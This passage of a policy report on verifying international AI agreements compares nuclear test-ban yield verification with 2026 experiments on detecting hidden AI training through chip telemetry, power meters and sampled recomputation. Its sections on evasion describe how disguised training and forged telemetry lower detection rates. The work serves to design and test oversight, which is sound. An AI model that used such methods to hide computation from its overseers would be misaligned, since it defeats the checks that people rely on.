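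Seismologists estimated yield in two steps. They averaged the strength of the ground waves at many distant stations into a magnitude, *M*. Then they converted it into a yield, *q*, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*A* and *B* are constants from past tests. The bias correction is needed because the crust and upper mantle differ between test sites (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks bigger from far away. The effect can be large. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

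American officials put the uncertainty of this method at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that Soviet readings needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the value the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This had the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold on a detector. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, every Soviet test was within the range expected from a country that kept to the limit.

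President Reagan wanted to replace seismic measurements taken from far away with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how fast the cable shortens. The physicist Lamb explains that the wave starts out faster in a larger explosion, so its speed indicates the yield. The method is more intrusive than seismology because the other side's staff have to work at the test site.

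The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, based on four experiments in Nevada. That accuracy depended on careful preparation, because an error of one meter in the distance to the bomb could change the result by about 50 kilotons. The result also depended on which data were used. For a 62-kiloton American test, one time window gave an average of 110 kilotons and a slightly narrower one gave 60. An AI trial should therefore set its method of analysis before anyone sees the data.

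### The Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site using an on-site method. Scientists also took seismic readings.

| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| **CORRTEX** (claimed factor of 1.3) | 155 to 163 kilotons | Not released |
| **Seismic** (claimed factor of 2 from distant stations) | 140 kilotons | 118 kilotons |

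The Nevada results embarrassed Washington because CORRTEX, its preferred instrument, measured the American test above the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic reading was below it. A Soviet news agency ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department replied that the test had complied, which was quite possible. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield anywhere from about 125 to 212 kilotons.

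*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimates the yield of the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations within 750 km and a formula derived from Nevada tests. Van der Vink and Paine report that the US government refused to release the Soviet yield, even though the Soviet Union had agreed to its publication. Outsiders therefore could not compare the two methods at Semipalatinsk.

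Two explosions could not have established the error of either method anyway. A better argument for seismology was that scientists could combine several kinds of ground wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*)

If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, *F* is about 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random errors, so it would not remove the error from an incorrect bias correction. Seismologists therefore wanted the known yields of some Soviet tests to calibrate the site.

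In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Four of them had been recorded in Norway, and yield estimates from a single wave type were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. This was encouraging, but at 95% confidence, four successes out of four are compatible with up to 53% of readings falling outside that range. CORRTEX's claimed accuracy was also based on only four experiments.

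### What the measurements settled and what politicians settled

The experiment showed that two rivals could measure each other's nuclear tests on site. New protocols to the treaty then allowed on-site measurement, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The published seismic data supported the 1988 conclusion of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

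The answers to most of the other questions depended on politics. In 1974 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits. Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, considered a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate. Reagan did not, although seismology had not become less accurate.

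CORRTEX works only when both sides prepare for an explosion in advance, so it would be useless for enforcing a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that people hoping to slow progress toward a ban saw this limitation as a virtue. An AI agreement could have a similar problem if negotiators spent years perfecting a meter for declared chips while neglecting the search for undeclared ones.

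Writers on AI disagree about the lesson of this history. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that nuclear agreements came about largely because of technology, since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. *If you can't trust, then verify* supports this view with the example of American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that the main obstacles to strong verification were political. The test-ban dispute fits Panda and McKeon's view better, because better instruments gave politicians more options but did not determine which one they chose.

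### How much detection is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but every visit was also an opportunity for spying. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

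How much three or seven inspections a year could achieve depended on the number of unexplained tremors. Suppose there were 20 a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would find the test 15% of the time, and seven would find it 35% of the time. If better seismometers reduced the unexplained tremors to five, including the test, three inspections would find it 60% of the time. Before arguing over the yearly number of visits to data centers, negotiators should therefore ask how many unexplained alarms inspectors will have to investigate.

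The Nixon and Ford administrations judged verification by its consequences, reasoning that the United States would detect any sustained series of oversized tests and that a single undetected one would gain the Soviet Union little. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies a similar standard to AI, under which detection should come before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage. Daley likewise wants governments to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, which means before the host has trained and copied a forbidden model.

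Reagan administration officials planned for a worse case. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Most Soviet long-range missile warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, so even occasional tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, so a cheating country could not rely on measurement error to hide a violation.

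That reply leaves out false alarms. A permitted test at exactly 150 kilotons measures above 150 half the time, so a government that treated every such reading as a violation would repeatedly accuse a rival that was complying. The table shows what happens at different alarm thresholds, assuming the errors are random.

| Uncertainty | Alarm threshold | False alarms on an honest 150-kiloton test | Chance of catching one 300-kiloton test |
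|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kilotons | 50% | 97.5% |
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 2.5% | Over 99.9% |

Barker therefore had a point about single tests, because the older method would miss half of all 300-kiloton tests at a tolerable false-alarm rate. But ten such tests would set off at least one alarm 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, which supports Nixon and Ford's view of repeated cheating. The right standard depends on whether a single violation is enough to matter.

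Nobody knows whether a single missed violation would be decisive in AI. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in advanced AI might be lasting and decisive. One hidden training run could then be enough to gain that lead, even if inspectors would probably catch a second. Daley adds that a country expecting such a lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. If leads are short-lived, as Daley's proposal assumes, both sides can tolerate some missed violations in return for early warning of most. Panda and McKeon acknowledge that governments cannot ignore worst cases when the stakes are high, but they still regard avoiding worst-case planning as part of good verification.

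Demanding certainty also has drawbacks, as Field Test 34 showed. Only the hypothetical full access gave 100% correct calls, and the experts valued the information it would reveal at more than four times what X-rays revealed. Daley describes how such a demand can escalate. Fear of spying leads the host to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to argue for a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive access.

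To slow this cycle, Daley recommends joint tests in which both sides agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to try, and independent teams replicate the results. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for a process that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin before governments agree on a treaty.

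## Detecting hidden training from chip telemetry and power use

Researchers ran several short tests of AI verification in 2026, though no rival governments took part. Three examined whether physical measurements could show that chips were secretly training a model. Each used a different sensor and included disguised training.

### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradients, and then an update, which changes the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the same text through the finished model.

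Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single H200 chip and found that the update, though brief, did the most to make training recognizable. During the update the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its power dips briefly.

When many chips train one model, their power use also rises and falls together. They all compute at high power, draw less while they exchange gradients, and then start the next batch. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular drops in power on eight servers at once during training, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports the same pattern when several servers fine-tuned a model. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) analyzed a recording of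 16 H100 chips whose power followed a cycle of about 10 seconds. The chips drew about 11 kW for 5.7 seconds and 8.6 kW for the rest.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that these swings would reach 67 MW for 100,000 chips, assuming that every chip goes from idle to full power and back. In Parshall's recording, each chip's power draw swung by only about 150 watts. At that rate, the demand from 100,000 chips would still rise and fall by 15 MW every few seconds, which is about the average consumption of 12,500 American homes.

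Inference does not synchronize chips' power use in this way. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips shifting rapidly between reading prompts, generating text at lower power, and idling. Users send requests at irregular times, so these shifts partly cancel out across a building.

A detector has to follow the readings over time to use this difference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 35% of them had a ratio of computation to memory traffic typical of training. A snapshot of how hard the chip was working would not have distinguished these from training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns over time may also become harder to separate as training and inference methods converge.

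### Who controls each sensor

| Sensor | What it measures | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and other readings for each chip, about once a second | The work and the software that reports the readings |
| Current sensor on the board | Current into one chip, up to millions of times a second | The work, but not the readings |
| Meter at the building | Total power of many chips, ideally several times a second | The work and the electrical equipment between chips and meter |

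Telemetry is the cheapest option because data-center chips already produce it. But the readings reach the verifier through the host's software, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress them. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that nobody could tamper with the readings. To justify that assumption, a verifier would need a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, a signature on every reading, and proof that the monitoring software was unaltered. Their results apply more directly to a cloud company checking its customers, who don't control the machine, than to a treaty, under which the suspect would own it.

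A verifier can avoid forged readings by using its own current sensors, but someone has to attach one to every chip it wants to watch. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. Metering whole buildings takes far fewer instruments and works in existing facilities. But a building meter records only the combined power use of everything behind it, and ordinary power-smoothing equipment can weaken the signal before it reaches the meter.

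A verifier who owns the meter still cannot determine from total energy how much computing took place, because the same amount of electricity can power different amounts of work. The energy needed for one operation depends on the kind of operation and the state of the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100 chips and calculated the most hidden work that a reading of total energy could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading set almost no limit. They also constructed a work schedule that hid at least 41%.

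With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same percentage would allow 5,900 chips' worth of work, which is within the range Baker and colleagues consider significant. The three experiments on hidden training relied mainly on the pattern of the readings over time.

### What the three experiments found

Rahman and Tajdari gave a classifier labeled examples of training and other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the data-center B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 421 were training disguised with 20 families of evasion techniques. The classifier used nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second from each chip's built-in counters. It split the recordings into 30-second windows and classified each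 window by a vote of 400 decision trees.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These results include disguises of kinds that were in the classifier's training examples, so they are weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones. A chip produces 2,880 30-second windows a day, so a 3.06% false-alarm rate means about 88 false flags per chip per day. A verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone.

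The classifier did transfer well between chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine chip models out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on the one left out. Accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% for all nine, so a verifier might not need to collect examples from every new chip model before monitoring it.

Kimpson's H200 monitor learned only from permitted work, with no examples of training. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of inference windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

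The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, though with so little data the true false-alarm rate there could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. A host whose business is inference would want to know whether the rate is close to zero or close to that upper limit.

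The third experiment, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), used power measured at the level of the whole building. The researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. In each five-minute simulation, either a large training run or inference dominated the building's power, with eight smaller training jobs in the background.

Their detector looks for the repeating cycle of training. This is harder than it sounds because the cycle speeds up and slows down, for example when one overheated chip delays all the others. The detector cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on prominent frequencies without jumping around. The score of a path is

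*V* = (*C* − *J*) / *N*

where *C* is the total prominence along the path, *J* is the number of frequency steps it moves up or down, and *N* is the number of frames. A real training cycle that drifts slowly earns a high *C* and a low *J*. Random fluctuations from inference can't do both for long. The detector takes the best path and raises an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of honest simulations pass.

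When the host did not try to hide, it detected at least 96% of runs. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the cycle was perfectly steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the averaging time was one second, detection dropped to 32%. Utility meters usually record one value every 15 minutes, as Parshall notes, so a verifier would have to install a faster meter or reconfigure the existing one.

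The main weakness is the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half on published measurements but designed the inference half themselves and did not check it against real data. Parshall came closer to a field test by adding the recorded power of real training jobs to real recordings from electrical grids. Those jobs were small and had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds, whereas the detector tested in the simulation searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Cycles measured elsewhere in large-scale training mostly fall within the detector's range, but a trial would still have to measure the range of cycle lengths on the host's own hardware before fixing the detector's settings.

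### What the evader knows

The rates above depend heavily on how well the person hiding the training understands the detector. The table gives the share of windows detected, except for the first telemetry figure, which is overall accuracy on ordinary work.

| The evader | Chip telemetry | Current sensor | Building meter (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to hide | 98% | 94–100% (Gargiulo and Kulp) | At least 96% |
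| Uses a disguise new to the detector, without seeing how the detector works | 59–100% | 48–100% (Gargiulo and Kulp); at least 99.9% (Kimpson) | Not tested |
| Knows how the detector works | 43–87% | Not tested | 27% at worst |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest figure to at least 98% by adding a rule designed for that particular disguise, so the improvement doesn't show how well the detector would work against a new one.

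The 43% detection rate for telemetry, often quoted as the worst case, already includes a response by the defender. Rahman and Tajdari played both sides over five rounds. In the last round, the evader could inspect the previous round's classifier, and the best disguise cut that classifier's detection rate to 6%. The defender then trained the classifier on examples of other disguises made with the same inside knowledge, which raised detection of disguises it had not seen to between 43% and 87%. Once trained on examples of a particular disguise, the classifier detected it every time.

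So the result depends on whether the verifier can update the detector, and how quickly. If a treaty fixed one version for two years, the 6% would be more relevant than the 43%. A trial should test the exact version the parties would install and measure how long the defender takes to recover after a new disguise succeeds.

Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with inside knowledge a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a company stealing the classifier from a regulator. That fits a national regulator, which can keep its methods secret, but it fits a treaty between rivals much less well. Neither side would want to install a device whose workings only the other side knew, because it could contain a rule for making false accusations or a channel for stealing secrets. Both would insist on inspecting the detector and would then know exactly what they had to evade, so full knowledge would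 be the normal case. In the simulated building experiment, the evader already knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications.

The parties can publish the method but keep the sampling times secret. The host then can't prepare for a particular measurement and has to maintain its disguise throughout the run. This helps if the disguise is expensive or difficult to keep up, but not if it works equally well at any time.

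A second reply is to use several sensors. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a cheap smart plug and compared the power at the wall with the chip's own readings. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. This extra activity was obvious at the wall but left no trace in the chip's telemetry. But adding sensors adds false alarms if any one of them can trigger an investigation. The same disguise might also fool two sensors at once, so their detection rates can't be combined as if they were independent.

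The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training, by 28% to 69%. The one that worked best in the building simulation needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model, at least in a small test with 30 million parameters. On the same chips, a 12-week run would then take about 23 weeks. That delay would probably put off a company, but a government might accept it if it believed the model would give it a decisive lead. A trial should therefore report the slowdown and extra computation, but not count them as detection.

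The 43% figure may be too pessimistic for large runs. It came from training on a single chip, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over up to eight chips. Communication between chips provides more to detect. But Rahman and Tajdari did not give the evader inside knowledge in the multi-chip tests, so nobody has measured how well the classifier detects multi-chip training by an evader who has it, which is the case that matters most to a treaty.

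### Most alarms may be false

In the earlier example of rare violations, 1% of the weeks contained one. Suppose violations are rarer still, with hidden training on one server-day in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those days but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 server-days, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with hidden training and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, would be real.

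In general, if *b* is the share of days with a violation, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Raising the detection rate hardly helps here. Even if a detector caught every violation, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

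The same formula explains why one of Rahman and Tajdari's figures would not hold outside the laboratory. In their data, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training, which was possible because more than half of all the windows were training. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one training window in 1,000, about 3% of flags would be correct.

A second, independent test can eliminate most of the false alarms from a detector like the one in the example. If inspectors apply another test with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate to the 1,094 alarms, it confirms about 90 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones. About 90% of the remaining alarms are then real, while the overall detection probability falls only from 95% to 90%. The second test has to rely on different evidence, though. An unusual but legitimate job that set off a false alarm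 on one power sensor would probably set one off on another, so rerunning the work would be a better second test.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that a chip is doing something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never improved a model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to the anomalies that nuclear inspectors follow up. Treaty drafters would need to state that a first alarm is not yet an accusation. Otherwise, an honest host in the example would face 999 accusations in every 100,000 server-days.

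### How quickly the evidence adds up

A sensor close to the chip can work within seconds. The median delay in Kimpson's experiment was three seconds, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with 30. A building meter may need longer, because a disguised run can look legitimate in most five-minute windows and be detectable in only a few.

The obvious approach is to raise an alarm at the first suspicious window. But a day has 288 five-minute windows, and with a 1% false-alarm rate in each, an honest building would have at least one false alarm on about 94% of days (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸), if the windows were independent. Kimpson and colleagues therefore let the evidence accumulate. For each window they calculated *p*, the share of honest simulated windows with a score at least as high, and turned it into a multiplier:

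*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

They multiplied these values together as the day went on and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. If only 1% of honest windows score as high as a given window, that window has an *e* of 5, and five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A typical honest window, with *p* around 0.5, has an *e* of 0.7 and lowers the product. On honest data *e* averages 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In simulations, 2,000 honest days produced three false alarms, close to the two expected.

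The table shows how soon this method caught the two disguises that were hardest to detect.

| Time watched | Hardest disguise | Second hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |

These times are short compared with a frontier training run, which takes weeks or months. In the earlier example of a 12-week run and a four-week diplomatic response, inspectors had eight weeks to reach a conclusion, so an alarm on the first day would leave them nearly all of that time to investigate. A verifier could also wait for stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms. However, a small fine-tuning job that finishes within an hour would escape detection more often than not if it used the hardest disguise to detect.

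Watching a run for longer doesn't always help. Of the 200 simulated runs with the hardest disguise, 26 went undetected through the first day, and for 25 the evidence did not grow on average. Those 25 runs had cycles at which the disguise worked especially well, and some produced hardly more suspicious windows than honest inference. The 27% detection rate for a single window was an average over runs that were easy to catch and runs that were almost invisible. If the windows had been independent, that rate would have made it practically impossible to escape detection for a whole day. A trial should therefore follow complete runs and report the share it catches by each deadline, because extrapolating from the detection rate for a short window can be badly wrong.

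Nobody has done this with a real training run of the size a treaty would cover. The longest hidden episode in Kimpson's experiment lasted four minutes, and the day-long runs were simulated. The delays were also measured only up to the alarm, and none of the three experiments measured how long people would need to find its cause.

### Honest work missing from the tests

A false-alarm rate applies only to the kinds of honest work included in the test. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They acknowledge leaving out several common uses of data centers, among them inference for many users at once. Such inference may be the main use of a large AI company's chips.

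Even a small gap in the test can matter. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate on everything in the test but always flags an untested job that takes up 2% of the host's time, its actual false-alarm rate is about 3%. In the earlier example, the share of alarms that are real would then fall from 9% to 3%.

Kimpson found such a case by running two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on new recordings. One version flagged every new window of prompt reading as training, even though Gargiulo and Kulp's own inference recordings covered a model reading prompts but not generating text. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The original and new recordings both came from an H200 at the same company, so a detector may need retesting after fairly small changes in the workload or the measuring equipment.

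Some legitimate sources also produce a regular cycle in power use. Kimpson and colleagues mention large-batch inference with no user waiting, such as bulk evaluation, and the chips' own power-management circuits. If the treaty allows small training runs, these will produce exactly the kind of cycle the detector looks for. It is hard to tell from a building meter whether the cycle comes from a permitted run or a forbidden one.

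Conditions also change over time, which can raise the false alarm rate. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of permitted inference on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% later in the same run. Parshall set detectors to give one false alarm a day on real grid recordings, and the typical result was close to that. But in 3 of 18 tests on one type of reading, false alarms were 7 to 13 times as frequent as intended, because the other electrical loads on the line had changed since calibration. Setting the threshold from more recent data did not reliably help. The simulated building had no changes of this kind, so its 1% is probably optimistic.

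Leaving permitted work out of the recordings can also make a monitor miss hidden training. Kimpson's system used one set of recordings to define what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When both sets left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, and anyone would have noticed the mistake. When only the first set left it out, the idle recordings in the second looked so unusual that they pushed the threshold far too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms to reveal the mistake.

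Inspectors can catch this failure by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor flags it. In one such test, the working monitor flagged every window and the broken one flagged 0.17%. Undisguised training is too easy a test, however, because Kimpson found that a monitor could still detect it after losing the ability to detect a disguised run. The verifier should therefore use examples about as hard to detect as the cheating it fears, and repeat the check throughout the trial. It should also supervise the recording of permitted work.

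## Checking workloads by recomputing random samples

A power sensor can reveal that a chip is doing something unusual, but not what it is computing. To find that out, a verifier can rerun a recorded workload on other machines and compare the result with the recorded output. Rerunning everything would take a second data center, so the verifier reruns only a random sample. Naci Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how two rival states could do this without showing each other their data.

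### From network tap to verdict

The design starts by closing off a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred for inference, so that data can enter and leave only through cables that the verifier monitors. Guards and sensors watch for other routes, such as radio signals. The design is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, so the verifier tries to account for everything that leaves. It does not directly stop the host from running hidden work inside, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

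A user's request would pass through the system as follows:

1. A network tap copies the request and the answer, along with all other traffic on the cable. It calculates a commitment for each group of data packets and sends only the commitments to the verifier. The host sees the same signal and recalculates the commitments to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
2. The host stores the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the piece of work that each commitment belongs to.
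3. At any later time, the verifier picks commitments at random and challenges the host to produce the data behind them, which the host can no longer alter unnoticed.
4. The host sends that data into an isolated room in its own data center, with the details needed to repeat the calculation. The room holds at least three sets of computers. The host trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
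5. Each set checks the data against the commitments, reruns the work and compares the output with the record. It then checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If all the sets agree, the room releases a verdict. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the list of commitments checked.

The working paper's design also guards against a corrupted machine in the room. The fast chips that rerun the work receive the inputs but not the recorded output, so they can't copy it.

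The fifth step tests both whether a workload can be reproduced and whether the treaty permits it. A trial should score these separately, because a declared training run could reproduce perfectly and still break the treaty. A permitted request could also fail to reproduce if someone logged the wrong software version.

A record can also reproduce correctly and still be fake. A host might train a model in secret and invent a harmless workload for the records. Baker and colleagues suggest several constraints to make this harder. If the verifier accounts for all the host's computing, little is left over for constructing fakes. Records of a training run should show the model improving at about the rate that scaling laws predict, and they should not join pieces of different runs.

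This is still a proposal, which Cankaya published to invite criticism. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a version called the Glass Perimeter and says that it is at an early stage but that most of the remaining work is engineering. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### How much can escape the sample

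Suppose the verifier rechecks a random share *p* of all computations and the host slips in *k* illicit ones. All of them escape the sample with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1%, a host that runs 100 illicit computations has about a 10% chance of getting caught. The chance rises to 63% at 1,000 illicit computations and 90% at about 2,300. If a recheck exposed an illicit computation only half the time, the host would have to run about 4,600 for the chance to reach 90%.

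Since the result depends heavily on how much cheating the organizers stage, a trial is more informative if it fixes the probability of detection and reports the smallest violation it can catch with that probability. For a 90% chance of detection, *k* is about 2.3/*p*. Any smaller violation has more than a 10% chance of escaping, and governments can compare the reported size with the size they consider significant. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a cryptographic scheme for proving what an AI provider ran, similarly guarantees that the share of computation outside the permitted error and the share of wrongly chosen words are both below published thresholds.

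The verifier can also choose a fixed number of checks instead of a share of records to recheck. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that falsified 0.1% of its records. This holds whether the host has a million records or a billion, but 0.1% of a larger fleet is more computing, as with the sampled racks. The table uses the working paper's example fleet of 200,000 chips and assumes every record represents the same amount of work.

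| Checks in a day, all passed | Share of false records ruled out with 95% confidence | That share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 5,900 chips |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 2,000 chips |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 600 chips |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 200 chips |

Running 100 checks in one day could miss hidden work on thousands of chips. But if the host cheats at a steady rate, 100 checks a day for 30 days can rule out as much hidden work as 3,000 checks in one day. This approach is useful only if governments can wait 30 days for the result.

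### Capping the size of each computation

Whether 2,300 illicit computations matter depends on how large each one is. If each uses one chip for at most an hour, they total at most about 14 weeks on one chip, which is far too little to train an advanced model. If each can use 100 chips for a day, they could total about 2,700 chips running for 12 weeks, which is within the range Baker and colleagues consider significant. The largest violation likely to go undetected is the number of illicit computations multiplied by the maximum size of each, so without a maximum size there is no limit on what the host could hide. The verifier could sample large computations more often, but only if it could reliably tell which ones were large.

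*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a set of caps that inference can meet but frontier training cannot. The host first commits to a fixed model and its code. The host's work is compartmentalized if it can be split into separate computations that each start from this model, take in a small input, produce a small output and use limited computing.

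Inference fits this description because an answer depends only on the model and the prompt. In training, each step depends on the weights from all the earlier steps. To disguise a training step as a separate computation, a host would have to supply those weights in the input. A prompt of a million tokens (words or word fragments) takes up about 2 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, a million times as much. The host could instead start again from the original model and repeat all the training so far, but that would exceed the cap on computing.

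The verifier can check these limits without reading the host's code. It needs to know how much data went in, how much came out and how much computing the rerun could have used. No one would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model, which is one of the hardest parts of the fifth step.

Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose. A trial can't test every possible algorithm, but it can give a red team the caps and measure how much training the team fits under them. Small fine-tuning jobs are a likely gap, since an update of a few megabytes can change a model's behavior. The trial should also measure how much honest work the caps would block. A request that includes hours of video, for example, would far exceed the 2-megabyte cap.

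Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but does not use recomputation. Its method limits the traffic in and out of each group of chips and sends users' requests to the groups at random, which makes it harder to coordinate training across the groups. Without recomputation, an honest host would have no mismatches to explain, but the verifier would not learn whether any particular answer came from the declared model.

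### Why honest work may not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip performs huge numbers of such additions, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests it is handling at once).

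Most of these differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with its randomness switched off gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far a recorded answer departs from what the verifier would expect. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier has the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the choice. It feeds the recorded text through the model and calculates, for each token,

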